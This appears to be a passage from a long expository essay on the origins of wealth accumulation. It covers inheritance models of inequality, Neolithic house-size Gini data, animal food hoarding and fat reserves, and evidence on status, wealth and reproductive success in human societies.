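The link between inheritance and inequality follows from a simple model. Take the logarithm of each family's wealth, measured from the population average, so that equal steps are equal percentage changes. A child's log wealth is β times the parents' log wealth, plus a shock that stands for luck and everything else, such as a cattle disease or a good marriage:

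$$w_{child} = \beta\, w_{parent} + \varepsilon$$

If the shocks are unrelated to the parents' wealth, the variance among the children is β² times the variance among the parents, plus the variance of the shocks. Inequality stops changing when both generations have the same variance. Solving for that point gives the long-run spread, as a standard deviation:

$$\sigma_w = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\beta^2}}$$

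With β at 0.13, the long-run spread is 1.01 times the spread of the shocks, so almost all inequality comes from one generation's luck. The ratio rises to 1.26 with β at 0.61 and would be 2.29 at 0.9. It grows without limit as β approaches 1, because families then keep nearly all of what earlier generations gained.

Moving from 0.13 to 0.61 thus increases the spread by only about a quarter. If the logarithm of wealth follows a bell curve, that would raise a Gini coefficient of 0.20 to about 0.25. In this model, inheritance alone can't make foragers as unequal as herders. Part of the remaining gap arises because material wealth was more unequal than the other kinds in all four types of society, and herders and farmers depend on it more. Their wealth may also be subject to larger shocks, since a drought can halve a herd in one season but not an adult's weight. The researchers had no data on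 the size of shocks, so nobody knows how much this contributed.

Smith and colleagues also found that the more a kind of wealth mattered in a type of society, the more strongly it passed to children (a correlation of 0.78). They consider this consistent with parents making a special effort to pass on whatever will help their children most. The pattern would fit a bequest motive, but cattle are also easier to hand over than strength or skill, even if parents didn't acquire the cattle for their children.

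### Ten thousand years of house sizes

Archaeologists can estimate inequality in Neolithic societies by measuring their houses. In 2025 the Global Dynamics of Inequality (GINI) project published the largest collection of such measurements so far. *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* (Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025) uses 47,019 residences from 1,173 sites, spanning more than 10,000 years. Each site had at least five houses from about the same time, and the researchers calculated a Gini coefficient for the site from the houses' floor areas, including storage space. They dated each site by the number of years since farming had become common in its area, so they could compare Mesopotamia with Mexico even though farming started at different times in the two regions.

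| Years since farming became common locally | Sites | Mean Gini | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before farming, or without it | 121 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0 to 1,500 | 367 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 | 335 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 | 241 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 4,500 or more | 103 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Inequality hardly rose during the first 1,500 years of farming. The delay was somewhat shorter in Asia and longer in Europe. In small settlements outside any larger hierarchy of villages and towns, inequality stayed near 0.25 even after they took up farming. Some of the change from row to row reflects which regions archaeologists have dug, because the rows do not follow the same places through time. Central Mexico supplies 107 sites to the third row, and Britain supplies 157 of the 241 sites in the fourth.

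The delay fits the finding that horticulturalists are no more unequal than foragers. Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality*, sorted the sites by whether labour or land limited production. Where land is plentiful, a household's harvest depends on how many workers it has, and parents cannot bequeath free people. An ox team lets one farmer work far more ground, so land becomes the limit on production, and parents can bequeath both land and oxen. The mean Gini was 0.239 at 734 labour-limited sites and 0.394 at 442 land-limited ones. The smaller set of sites with measurable storage space shows the same contrast.

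Bogaard and colleagues also report that early fortified sites tended to be fairly equal, while later ones were unequal. The early walls seem to have protected people, and the later ones property. This is close to Rousseau's suggestion that wealth created a new need for protection, though walls that protected property would also have protected the people inside.

### Growth or institutions?

The project's members disagree about how far population growth explains the rise in inequality. Kohler and colleagues emphasise its role. As populations grew, land became scarce and some settlements came to dominate others. Households that moved to the larger centres left behind neighbours who had expected them to share, and the best-placed households in those centres could profit from trade, tribute and political influence. Inequality was consistently higher in the dominant settlements than in those below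 them, and the gap widened over time.

In *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, Feinman, Quequezana and Green (2025) reply that growth made high inequality possible but not inevitable. Across all sites, the number of levels in the political hierarchy accounts for only 16 percent of the variation in Gini coefficients. Teotihuacan in Mexico, Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley and classical Athens were large cities with fairly equal housing, and all three had collective forms of government. Among sites with at least 50 measured houses, hierarchy alone accounts for 27 percent of the variation, while hierarchy and how far rulers concentrated power together account for 42 percent.

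The figures for government need some caution because regional experts judged it partly from architecture, so a palace could make a site look autocratic and also raise its Gini coefficient. This could well inflate the result, though it probably doesn't explain all of it. In a companion paper based on the same database of houses, Ortman and colleagues find that a settlement's population explained only about 6 percent of the variation in inequality, and the average productivity of its region and period only about 13 percent. In Archaic Greece and several other places, houses became larger and more equal at the same time.

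The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and several researchers co-wrote papers on both sides. Kohler and colleagues accept that government affects how unequal a society becomes, while Feinman and colleagues accept that the most unequal sites appear late and in larger political systems. The evidence supports a combined view, in which scarce land and large populations increased how unequal a society could become, and institutions strongly influenced how close it came to that limit.

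### What a floor plan leaves out

House size is a better guide to income than to wealth. Ortman and colleagues found that total floor area rises with the size of a preindustrial settlement at about the rate that theory predicts for incomes, and they treat inequality in housing as a minimum estimate of inequality in wealth. Excavators usually can't tell an owner from a tenant, so they can't count the other houses a landlord owned. Some people in large houses were servants, and enslaved people often lived in buildings that are hard to find.

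Early wealth may have left no mark on houses. Darmangeat points out that it may have consisted mainly of animals that people gave as payments and then killed at feasts. At Çatalhöyük, a Neolithic town in Turkey, residents displayed cattle skulls. Some archaeologists think the town was egalitarian, but Darmangeat, following Testart, thinks the skulls may commemorate the feasts of the rich. The sample also underrepresents the tropics and mobile peoples, whose dwellings rarely survive.

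Even a perfect measure of inequality would not show how much people had accumulated. But houses in Asia and Europe got larger over the long run as they became more unequal, so total wealth probably grew too.

### Changed opportunities or changed desires

Kohler and colleagues suggest that, between 1,500 and 3,000 years after farming became common, material wealth became the best means for many successful households to raise more surviving children. They date "our pronounced tendency as a species toward accumulation" from then. However, this tendency could have begun without any new desire. The archaeologist Brian Hayden holds that every society contains some ambitious people, whom he calls aggrandizers, and that they turned to material wealth once conditions allowed it. Darmangeat rejects this as an explanation of new institutions such as bride price. He argues that what people want depends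 on the society they live in, so the desire for wealth itself needs a historical explanation.

Most farming societies had storable grain for well over a thousand years before they became very unequal. This delay doesn't show whether the desire for more was constant. People may have badly wanted more but failed to get it, because land was still plentiful, early harvests may have left little to spare, and neighbours may have gone on demanding shares. Or they may have been content until towns gave them richer neighbours to envy. Both explanations fit the excavated evidence equally well, with small, similar houses in the early layers and larger, less equal ones above them.

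## Why do animals store food and fat?

Many animals also build up stores, without money, bride price or richer neighbours to copy. *Food hoarding* (Brodin, 2019) uses the word "hoarding" for food kept outside the body, as distinct from fat. A nutcracker, a bird of the crow family, may store tens of thousands of nuts a year. According to estimates collected in *The Effect of Dominance on Food Hoarding* (Brodin, Lundborg and Clark, 2001), stored food makes up 70 to 100 percent of the winter diet of Clark's nutcracker and 25 to 85 percent of the diet of the willow tit, a small woodland bird.

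One explanation for storing food and fat is that it keeps animals alive through the winter. This is an ultimate explanation, meaning one about why the behavior evolved, so a tit need not fear the winter or even know that one is coming. It doesn't fully explain hiding food, because any animal that finds a hidden nut can eat it. An animal that hid nothing and ate what others had hidden would get the safety without the work, and its descendants might replace those of the hoarders.

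### The hoarder's advantage

In a model published in 1978 by the biologists Malte Andersson and John Krebs, hoarding can evolve when owners are substantially more likely than other animals to recover the food they hid, as Zwolak, Clement and colleagues (2021) explain in *Mast seeding promotes evolution of scatter-hoarding*.

A simplified version of the argument needs only four quantities. Let $b$ be the value of a stored seed to whoever eats it in winter, and $c$ the cost of hiding it, in energy, lost time and exposure to predators. The owner finds the seed with probability $p_{own}$, and each other member of the group finds it with probability $p_{other}$. Hoarders and non-hoarders steal equally well from everybody else, so those gains cancel out. What remains is the owner's gain from its own seed, $p_{own}b - c$, against the non-hoarder's gain from the same seed, $p_{other}b$. The hoarder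 comes out ahead if

$$(p_{own} - p_{other})\,b > c$$

In a hypothetical flock of five, four birds hide one seed each and the fifth hides none. A seed is worth 10 units in winter, and hiding it uses up 2. If owners recover 40 percent of their own seeds and each other bird finds 10 percent, a hoarder gets an average of 4 units from its own seed and 3 from the other hoarders' seeds, which leaves 5 after subtracting the 2 units used for hiding. The fifth bird gets 4. If owners have no advantage and every bird finds 16 percent of the hidden seeds, the fifth bird gets 6.4 units and each hoarder is left with 4.4, so hoarding should die out even though the flock eats just as much.

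This comparison is only between members of one flock. If a bird lost only 1 unit by hiding a seed and had no advantage in recovering it, a flock of five hoarders would get 7 units each. A bird that stopped hoarding would drop to 6.4. It would beat its four companions, who would drop to 5.4, but do worse than hoarders in other flocks. So when birds compete mainly with the wider population, hoarding could persist without a recovery advantage, especially in small flocks, where each bird gets a larger share of its own seeds. Brodin and colleagues cite a 1998 model by Tom Smulders in which the advantage was also unnecessary, but they think real hoarders have one, whether from memory for hiding places, an area they have to themselves, or individual preferences for certain kinds of spot.

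### Theft

Animals protect their stores in two main ways. Larder hoarders keep their food in one or a few places and guard it. Scatter hoarders hide food in many places, often one item in each. They can't guard all these places, but a thief that finds one takes only a small part of the store.

Animals that store food in one place can lose very little of it to theft. North American red squirrels defend territories around a midden, a traditional store of cones. Donald and Boutin marked cones in the Yukon and found that other squirrels stole only 0.3 percent of them, a much lower rate than researchers had reported for red squirrels in other regions (*Intraspecific cache pilferage by larder-hoarding red squirrels (Tamiasciurus hudsonicus)*, 2011). Only 14 percent of the squirrels stole any. When the researchers removed some owners, younger squirrels with smaller stores were the most likely to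 steal. In a thesis on pilfering in the same region, Donald (2010) found that survival over the winter depended on how many cones a squirrel had cached. The safety account predicts this, although a strong squirrel might both gather more cones and survive better for other reasons.

Scatter hoarders lose far more than the Yukon squirrels did. Vander Wall and Jenkins (2003), in *Reciprocal pilferage and the evolution of food-hoarding behavior*, estimate that they typically lose 2 to 30 percent of the hoard per day. At 2 percent a day, about 13 percent of an untouched hoard would be left after a hundred days. At 30 percent, about half would be gone in two days. Zwolak and colleagues report that in most studies, rodents were only two to four times as likely to recover their own cache as an animal that had never seen it.

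Vander Wall and Jenkins argue that hoarders can tolerate such losses because the thieves hoard too. A chipmunk that loses seeds to a neighbour can later steal seeds from the neighbour's caches. This resembles cooperation, but each animal acts in its own interest. In their model, such a system can withstand animals that steal without storing.

The evidence for this is mixed. In Sichuan, Cha, Li and colleagues (2025) let a large scatter-hoarding rat hide seeds in an enclosure overnight, then removed it and let in another rodent the next night (*Cache Pilfering Risks Vary With Seed Species and Pilferers*). Of five species, the scatter-hoarding rat itself stole the most, and it also hid more of its stolen seeds again than any other species did. So at least some stolen seeds go back into hidden stores. But because the owner was gone, the experiment could not show whether owners recover their losses.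 If mutual theft made losses harmless, animals would also have little reason to prevent it, yet many try to. *Chickadees are selfish group members when it comes to food caching* (2010) reports that chickadees moved their caches out of sight when a familiar member of their own group was watching. When nobody was watching, they used all the available sites equally.

Zwolak and colleagues offer a different solution, based on trees such as beech that produce huge seed crops every few years and little in between. Mice starve in the lean years, so few are left to steal hidden seeds when the next big crop falls. The crop also provides more food than a mouse can turn into offspring at once, so it gives up little by hiding the rest. In their model, both effects favour hoarding, and more strongly when the good years are rarer and richer. The model also includes the risk, left out of the simple formula,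 that the owner dies before it needs the seeds. At the survival rate they use for yellow-necked mice, 77.5 percent a month, only about 36 percent live through the four months between storing seeds and needing them. A mouse that eats and breeds now may therefore leave more descendants than one that saves.

### How much should a bird store?

Even a perfectly safe store can be too big. Brodin and colleagues calculated the best size for birds such as the willow tit. Let $h$ be the number of items a bird stores and $h_0$ the number it could find in winter without storing anything. They assume that survival rises in proportion to total food, $h + h_0$, but that the work and danger of hoarding multiply it by $e^{-kh}$, where $k$ sets the cost. One more item then increases the food supply by the fraction $1/(h + h_0)$ and reduces survival by the fraction $k$. The best hoard is the one at which these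 are equal:

$$h^* = \frac{1}{k} - h_0$$

If this is negative, the bird should store nothing. Suppose that every 400 items stored reduce survival by about 1 percent, so that $1/k$ is 40,000. A bird that expects to find 10,000 items in winter should store 30,000. If it expects to find 25,000, it should store 15,000, and if it expects to find 40,000 or more, it should store none. If each stored item reduced survival by twice as much, the bird that expects to find 10,000 items should store only 10,000 instead of 30,000. For a given value of $k$, the bird aims for a fixed total of food and stores only what it doesn't expect to find.

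That formula applies to a bird that can't rob others. In many winter flocks, dominant birds can eat from subordinates' stores but not the reverse. If owners were no better than thieves at finding their own caches, dominants in the model would store nothing under the baseline conditions and live partly by theft. Brodin and colleagues know of no species in which dominants do this. When owners are four times as likely as thieves to find a cache, a dominant bird in the model stores 22,943 items and a subordinate 31,615. These totals depend on rough estimates of costs and food supplies, so the researchers put more trust in the ratio between them.

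Brodin and Lundborg (2003), in *Rank-dependent hoarding effort in willow tits (Parus montanus)*, tested the model in a field experiment. They found support for all three of its predictions:

- Birds stored more when the conditions ahead of them got worse.
- Subordinates stored at a higher rate than dominants.
- As conditions got worse, dominants increased their hoarding by a larger proportion than subordinates did.

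The first result fits the idea that animals store food for safety, and it resembles the way people save more when their income is uncertain. The second is more surprising if you think of wealth as a mark of rank, since the birds with the least power hoarded the most. For the dominant birds, being able to rob others is itself a kind of insurance. Dominant tits in the model simply eat what they steal, whereas a human chief who lives off other people's stores can also carry their grain to his own granary and end up with the largest store of all.

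### Body fat as insurance

Fat protects an animal against food shortage and, unlike a food store, can't be stolen, but a heavier body needs more energy, moves less well and gets injured more easily. *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity* (Bateson and Pepper, 2023) describes the insurance hypothesis, which holds that humans and other vertebrates have evolved mechanisms that add fat when access to food becomes unpredictable. Biologists first developed the theory in the 1980s for small birds, which have to balance the risk of starving against the risk of being caught by a hawk. An animal's chance of survival drops steeply when its reserves fall below some level, while each extra gram above that level does only a little more harm.

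A toy model shows how the best reserve depends on these risks. Let $x$ be the number of hours an animal could live on its fat. It faces a chance $q$ of a spell without food, which lasts $L$ hours on average and outlasts the reserve with probability $e^{-x/L}$. Each hour's worth of fat adds $a$ to the risk of being too slow for a predator. The total risk of death, when both risks are small, is roughly

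$$R(x) = q\,e^{-x/L} + a\,x$$

and it is lowest at

$$x^* = L \ln\!\left(\frac{q}{aL}\right)$$

If an animal has a 10 percent chance of a foodless spell, the spell lasts 5 hours on average, and each hour's worth of fat adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, the best reserve is 11.5 hours of fat. The total risk is then about 3.3 percent, compared with 10 percent with no fat. An animal carrying 24 hours of fat would almost never starve, but its total risk would be 4.9 percent. Beyond the best reserve, more fat still reduces the risk of starvation but increases the total risk. If the chance of a foodless spell doubles, the best reserve rises to 15 hours. If the added risk per hour of fat doubles instead, it falls to 8 hours. When the chance of a spell is 1 percent or less, the best reserve in this model is zero.

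Experiments on birds mostly support the central prediction. In one that Bateson and Pepper describe, researchers took food away from starlings for a random five hours on five days a week. After 19 weeks the birds had gained about 2.7 percent in weight relative to birds with constant food, although they had eaten slightly less. They also regrew feathers more slowly, and their telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that wear down with age, shortened faster. This suggests that some of the energy for the fat came from using less to maintain their bodies. In four other experiments, starlings gained about 3 percent within a week. But zebra finches don't show the effect, and starlings lost weight when an unpredictable schedule cut their feeding time by 40 percent instead of 29 percent, probably because they weren't getting enough food to add to their reserves.

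### The 2025 starling experiment

In most of these experiments food was both irregular and unpredictable, so they could not show which of the two mattered. Parker, Nolan and colleagues (2025), in *Ability to predict irregular periods of food depriviation improves body-weight regulation*, tried to separate them. Sixteen starlings each lost access to food for five hours on 16 of 32 days, at varying times. For eight birds, the inside of the food bowl turned green for the hour before each of these periods. The other eight saw green equally often, but it did not predict when the food would disappear.

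The researchers had preregistered their prediction that the warned birds would fill up during the green hour. The birds did learn the signal, but they responded by eating less. They then lost less weight than the others while the food was gone. Parker and colleagues infer that the warned birds had learned to lower their metabolism before the shortage began, though nobody measured their metabolism.

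The main prediction was that both groups would gain weight and that the unwarned birds would gain it faster. Both groups gained weight, by an average of 1.43 grams or 1.88 percent, but there was no evidence that the unwarned birds gained it faster. The unwarned birds were heavier overall once the analysis allowed for how recently each bird had gone without food, which Parker and colleagues count as support for the insurance hypothesis. They suggest they missed the difference in the rate of weight gain because they weighed the birds only every three or four days, often just after a period without food.

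That may be right, but the result is fairly weak support because each group had only eight birds. The two groups did not differ significantly at the start, so if the lack of a warning did make one group heavier, their weights must have diverged at some point, and the data don't show when. The experiment also had no group with constant food, so it can't show how much of the overall weight gain came from the irregular feeding. The clearest finding is that birds with a warning kept steadier weights, which suggests that information about danger can partly replace a reserve against it.

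### Food insecurity and weight in people

People who can't count on having enough food are somewhat more likely to be overweight, which makes sense if fat is insurance against shortage. A meta-analysis that Bateson and Pepper cite found that the odds of being overweight or obese were 21 percent higher among food-insecure people. Most of this difference comes from women in rich countries, whose odds were about 50 percent higher if they were food-insecure. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 40 percent of food-secure women were overweight, odds 50 percent higher would mean that 50 percent of food-insecure women were.

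The link doesn't prove that insecurity causes the weight, because poverty could cause both. No experiment has made people's food supply insecure and then measured their weight. The closest experiments changed only one part of the experience of food insecurity. Women who watched a video about coming food shortages then preferred more energy-rich foods. In another series of experiments, people ate either six meals a day or an irregular number between three and nine. In two of these studies, the researchers provided the same total amount of food on both schedules. People burned less energy digesting their food on the irregular schedule, but they didn't gain significant weight in two weeks.

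It is also unclear why the insurance explanation should hold mainly for women in rich countries. Bateson and Pepper suggest that extra fat may have greater disadvantages for men, so they benefit less from storing it, but they call this speculation. A simpler possibility is that people in poor countries often can't get enough food to gain weight, even if their bodies would store more fat. That would fit the results for starlings on the harsher schedule, but it doesn't explain the difference between the sexes.

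There is also contrary evidence from animals. *Understanding the contemporary high obesity rate from an evolutionary genetic perspective* (Wu and Xu, 2023) describes a review that combined 178 studies and found that animals generally gain fat when their food is secure, the opposite of what the insurance hypothesis predicts. Some of this conflict may come from treating scarce food and unpredictable food as the same thing, since only unpredictable food should lead to more fat. But if the response appears only when food is unpredictable and still plentiful, it is narrower than the hypothesis suggests.

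Wu and Xu also review a longer dispute about whether famines made humans prone to store fat. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel proposed that famines had favoured "thrifty" genes. John Speakman objected that severe famines were too rare to have done this, and killed mainly the old and the very young. Andrew Prentice replied that famine also lowers fertility, citing falls of 48 and 69 percent in northern England in 1597 and 1623. Speakman answered that births rebound afterwards. One genetic study found signs of positive selection in only 9 of 115 variants associated with body mass, and 5 of those 9 lower it. This counts against the idea that famine explains why some people are fatter than others. It is weaker evidence against the insurance hypothesis, because a flexible response that everybody inherits would not appear as a genetic difference between people.

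### Storing nothing, and storing for offspring

Many species don't hoard food. *The Individual Division of Food Hoarding in Autumn Brandt's Voles* (2024) lists other ways such animals survive shortages, including migrating, living off body fat, slowing their metabolism as in hibernation, and stealing. Flying to Africa for the winter works as well for a swallow as a full food store does for a squirrel. Storing also requires a surplus. In the simulations of *Evolutionary success of the thrifty genotype depends on both behavioral adaptations and temporal variability in the food environment* (2023), a greater capacity to store energy gave a slight advantage where food was scarce, and then only to agents with certain ways of foraging. Natural selection therefore hasn't given animals a general urge to accumulate. It favors storing where that is useful, and shapes the stores to suit the local winter,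 the risk of theft and the animal's other ways of surviving shortages.

Some stores also seem to be larger than their owner's safety requires. Boutin, Larsen and Berteaux (2000), in *Anticipatory parental care*, removed male red squirrels from middens next to 16 females in Alberta one October. They expected females that had never bred to move to the vacant sites, but no surviving female left her old midden. Seven of the 13 females that lived until spring had changed their territories to include a second midden. Six of these seven had raised young before, though they were no heavier and not significantly older than those that had not.

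The second midden brought the mothers no detectable benefit. They were no heavier in spring than experienced females with one midden, and their litters were no larger. But young squirrels need a midden to survive their first winter, and in all six cases in which a female with two middens raised young to weaning, one of her offspring settled on the extra one. The mothers had acquired the extra middens up to four months before they showed any sign of mating.

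Boutin and colleagues conclude that the mothers were providing for offspring they had not yet conceived. The groups were so small that a modest benefit to the mothers could have gone undetected, and a second midden might also be insurance against a much worse winter than the one they studied. However, a bad winter threatens a female whether or not she has bred, so insurance doesn't explain why nearly all the females that took a second midden were experienced mothers. In acorn woodpeckers, this provisioning can span many generations. Strauss and Shizuka describe granaries built up over generations, so a young woodpecker can start life with a storehouse its ancestors made.

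## Did natural selection make people want wealth?

People might want wealth because wanting it helped their ancestors leave more descendants. They need not think about descendants, just as a willow tit can store seeds without knowing that winter is coming. For this to be true, people with more wealth or higher rank must have raised more surviving children in past societies, those who wanted these things more must have tended to get them, and children must have inherited some of their parents' desire. If all this held for long enough, the desire would have spread. Wealth and status would then be proximate goals, and the extra descendants would be the ultimate explanation.

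### Why want a means for itself?

It isn't obvious why selection would make people want wealth. Only descendants count for fitness, so someone who wanted only descendants could work out when wealth would help and pursue it only then. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows that such a person would do best, but only if they understood accurately how the world works. Selection can't easily supply that understanding. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour whichever degree of liking works best. Innate knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health would take vastly more trial and error to evolve. Experience can't fill every gap either, because even generations of ample food don't rule out a famine next year.

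In their model, a person accepts or rejects an option. Accepting it leads to success, such as surviving long enough to reproduce, with probability $p$, and rejecting it leads to success with probability $q$. The person sees only rough signs of both probabilities and forms an estimate $\delta$ of the difference $p - q$. Success is worth 1 to the person, and selection can also attach a pleasure $y$ to accepting the option itself. The person accepts if $y + \delta > 0$, and the best pleasure for selection to attach is the one that satisfies

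$$E[\,p - q \mid \delta = -y\,] = 0$$

A person should be undecided exactly when accepting and rejecting are equally good on average. The best $y$ is zero if people judge borderline cases correctly, but if they undervalue the option in those cases, a liking for it corrects the mistake.

One of the paper's numerical examples can be applied to stored food if accepting means filling a store. The chance of success with a store is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the person knows it exactly. Without a store the chance is always one in three, but the person doesn't know this and guesses at random between 0 and 1. Someone with no liking for stores then succeeds 50 percent of the time. The best liking, $y = 1/3$, raises this to about 52.5 percent, and perfect knowledge would raise it to 55.6 percent. A simple liking for full stores therefore makes up for nearly half of the loss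 from not knowing the chance of success without one.

The theory doesn't imply that people should like everything useful. In another example, the best $y$ is negative, so selection should produce an aversion. Selection also wouldn't favor attaching pleasure to a benefit that people already understand. Someone who likes eating and knows that the granary holds next month's meals doesn't need a separate love of granaries. An inborn liking for wealth is more likely if wealth brought benefits that people underrated, such as protection from a kind of famine that nobody alive had seen. An inborn liking for rank may be less necessary, since Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that people may understand their social world better than the dangers of a hunt.

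### Status and children in 33 societies

It is easier to study whether wealth and rank led to more children. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies. It counted physical strength and size, hunting skill, material wealth and political influence as signs of a man's status. Its measures of reproductive success included surviving children, births, child deaths and the number of wives or affairs.

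Researchers have asked whether farming changed the rewards of status. If foragers were as egalitarian as many anthropologists believe, a high-ranking forager might have gained little from rank, and selection for status-seeking might have become strong only after people had fields and herds to compete for.

| | Results | Association between male status and reproduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
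| Foragers | 64 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.32 |
| Horticulturalists | 108 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Farmers | 101 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.34 |
| Herders | 15 | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| All 33 societies | 288 | 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| Nonhuman primates | 53 | 0.80 | 0.43 to 1.19 |

At low values these numbers are nearly the same as ordinary correlations, so status accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in men's reproductive success. Selection can act on differences this small if they persist for many generations. The scale stretches high values, so the primates' 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. The primate figure also covers only mating success, so the comparison with humans is rough. Foragers gained about as much from status as farmers did. Herders may have gained more, but 15 results are too few to tell.

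The link between a man's status and having children did not differ detectably whether his status came from strength, hunting, wealth or influence. Von Rueden and Jaeggi connect this with the anthropologist William Irons's 1979 remark that in most societies cultural success means doing the things that make biological success probable. The result is better evidence for an evolved desire to be respected than for an evolved desire to own things, since wealth was no more closely linked to having children than hunting skill was.

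The analysis also gives only limited support to safety as the ultimate explanation. If status had helped men mainly by protecting their children from hunger and disease, high-status men should have lost far fewer children. In societies that allowed polygyny, the association between status and child survival was only 0.08, compared with 0.25 for births and 0.20 for mating success. In monogamous societies, the association with child survival was close to zero. Status seems to have helped men get wives and father children more than it helped their children survive, although many children die of causes that no parent can prevent. The analysis covers only men, and von Rueden and Jaeggi think women may pursue status for different reasons.

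Among the Kipsigis of Kenya, a well-studied case, the relevant wealth is land. A man pays bridewealth to marry and may have several wives. *Kipsigis women's preferences for wealthy men* (Borgerhoff Mulder, 1990) reports strong correlations between how much land a man owned and how many wives he had. It also describes men's resources as primary determinants of how many children women raised. The research included a group of pioneers who settled in enemy territory from 1930. According to data notes by Borgerhoff Mulder (2007), 25 of these men had 181 sons between them, an average of more than seven each, because of polygyny.

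White (1989), in *Questioning the Correlational Evidence for Kipsigis Wealth*, objected that polygyny might produce both the extra children and wealth. This is plausible, since a man with several wives has more people to work his land. But he also has to pay bridewealth for each marriage, so the number of wives he has probably depends at least partly on his wealth.

### Rich people with small families

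In rich industrial societies, the link between wealth and number of children is much weaker and sometimes reversed. Birth rates there have fallen to the lowest levels on record, although people are richer than ever. A couple who could feed ten children usually stop at two. If people want wealth because it once led to more descendants, they are now getting wealthier without having more children.

Part of the change is that money no longer brings men several wives. The Turkana of Kenya also pay bridewealth in livestock. Among them, 42 percent of married herders had more than one wife, compared with 9 percent of married men in towns, according to *Socioeconomic status effects on health vary between rural and urban Turkana*.

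The size of the puzzle also depends on whose wealth researchers measure and how they measure it. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II* (Stulp, Sear and colleagues, 2016) used a survey that since 1979 has followed Americans born between 1957 and 1964. White and Hispanic men with higher incomes had more surviving children, while women with higher incomes had fewer. But higher net worth (assets minus debts) was associated with more children among white women and black men.

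The result for women's income may mostly reflect how having children affects income. Among white women, low income in the year before the interview was associated with a higher chance of a birth, but income two or three years earlier generally made no difference. This suggests women lost pay around the time they had a child, which makes sense in a country where maternity leave is usually unpaid. In Sweden, where leave is generous and depends on earnings, women with higher incomes are more likely to become mothers.

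This explains only part of the puzzle. Among white Americans, higher net worth made a first and second child more likely but a third less likely. Two-child families were about twice as common in this group as they would be if everyone had the same underlying birth rate. Money evidently helped people have the small number of children they wanted.

Wealth also tends to come with opportunities that lead people to have fewer children. In *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries*, Hackman and Hruschka (2020) tried to separate the effects of wealth and opportunity using surveys of 562,324 women. They used land and livestock to help measure what a household could afford, and education to help measure its access to paid work. Households that could afford more had slightly more children in most places, while those with better access to paid work consistently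 had fewer. The result depends on assumptions about what each measure indicates, but it suggests that extra resources raise fertility slightly when opportunities stay the same.

### Mistake or investment?

Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, attribute very small families to a mismatch between evolved mechanisms and a new environment. Among foragers, wealth was largely food, and extra food led to more births without any deliberate decision, because a well-fed mother could conceive again sooner. Land and money don't have this effect on the body. Parents also evolved to invest in their children's skills, because foraging takes many years to master. When wages depend on schooling, the same tendency leads them to spend more and more on each child. Many people also study and work for so long before starting a family that they have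 fewer children than they wanted. On this account, people now produce and consume more wealth, and have fewer children, than would maximise their fitness.

Contraception creates a simpler mismatch. Wanting sex led ancestors to have children, but people today can have sex without having children. Most Americans in the survey still had at least one child, though they could largely control whether to, and Stulp and colleagues take this as a sign that many people want children for their own sake.

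Other researchers have argued that small families are good for fitness in the long run, because parents with fewer children can give each one a better start. An ordinary trade-off of this kind doesn't explain why richer parents would have fewer, though. Suppose parents with wealth $W$ spend $i$ on each child, so that they can have $W/i$ children, and each child grows up to reproduce with probability $f(i)$. The expected number who do so is

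$$W\,\frac{f(i)}{i}$$

The best spending per child is the amount $i$ that makes $f(i)/i$ largest, which doesn't depend on $W$. If 10 units is best for a poor family, it is also best for a family three times as rich, which should therefore have three times as many children.

Hill and Reeve (2005), in *Low fertility in humans as the evolutionary outcome of snowballing resource games*, note that earlier models of natural selection all predicted that richer people would have more children. They get the opposite result by modeling a game where families split their effort between raising offspring and generating resources, and where a family line's long-run survival depends strongly on what it accumulates. Fertility should then be lower where resources are more plentiful and where extra accumulation sharply improves a line's chances of survival.

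A sketch that is not their own model shows how competition can do this. A family has $R$ units, spends one on each child and saves the rest, $a$. Its rivals save $A$ on average, and $m$ measures how strongly relative wealth affects whether a line survives. The family's long-run success is proportional to

$$(R - a)\left(\frac{a}{A}\right)^{m}$$

which is largest when it has $R/(m+1)$ children. With 12 units and $m = 1$, the best number is 6. With $m = 5$ it is 2. Once every family saves this much, $a$ equals $A$, and no line is any safer than if they had all saved less. But wealth alone still raises fertility in this sketch, since a family with 24 units and $m = 1$ should have 12 children. Richer families should have fewer only if relative wealth also matters more to them. With 24 units and $m = 5$, the best number is 4, compared with 6 for the poorer family with $m = 1$.

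### Four generations of Swedes

If having few children is a good long-run reproductive strategy, small families should eventually have more descendants than large ones. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, which followed about 14,000 people born at the university hospital in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929. They had information on these people's parents and used national registers to trace the group's descendants up to 2009.

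The investment brought social benefits. People from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more, were much more likely to enter university and later had higher incomes. The benefits were greatest in families that already had a high social position. The advantage faded over the generations, but some of it lasted to the parents' great-grandchildren. The parents' family size explained 2.0 percent of the variation in education among their children, 1.1 percent among their grandchildren and 0.3 percent among their great-grandchildren.

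Having fewer children did not lead to more descendants in later generations. Grandchildren and great-grandchildren from small families were no more likely to survive to 16 or marry by 40 than those from large families, and they had no more children of their own. Goodman and colleagues also estimated each cohort member's long-term fitness by adding up the future births expected from all living descendants, giving less weight to more distant relatives. People in the cohort had only 1.7 children on average, yet estimated fitness rose almost linearly with the number of children, even in large families.

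Cohort members whose parents were unskilled workers had an estimated fitness a tenth of a standard deviation lower than those whose parents had the best jobs, so high position did not itself reduce fitness. Having fewer children, for whatever reason, reduced the number of descendants.

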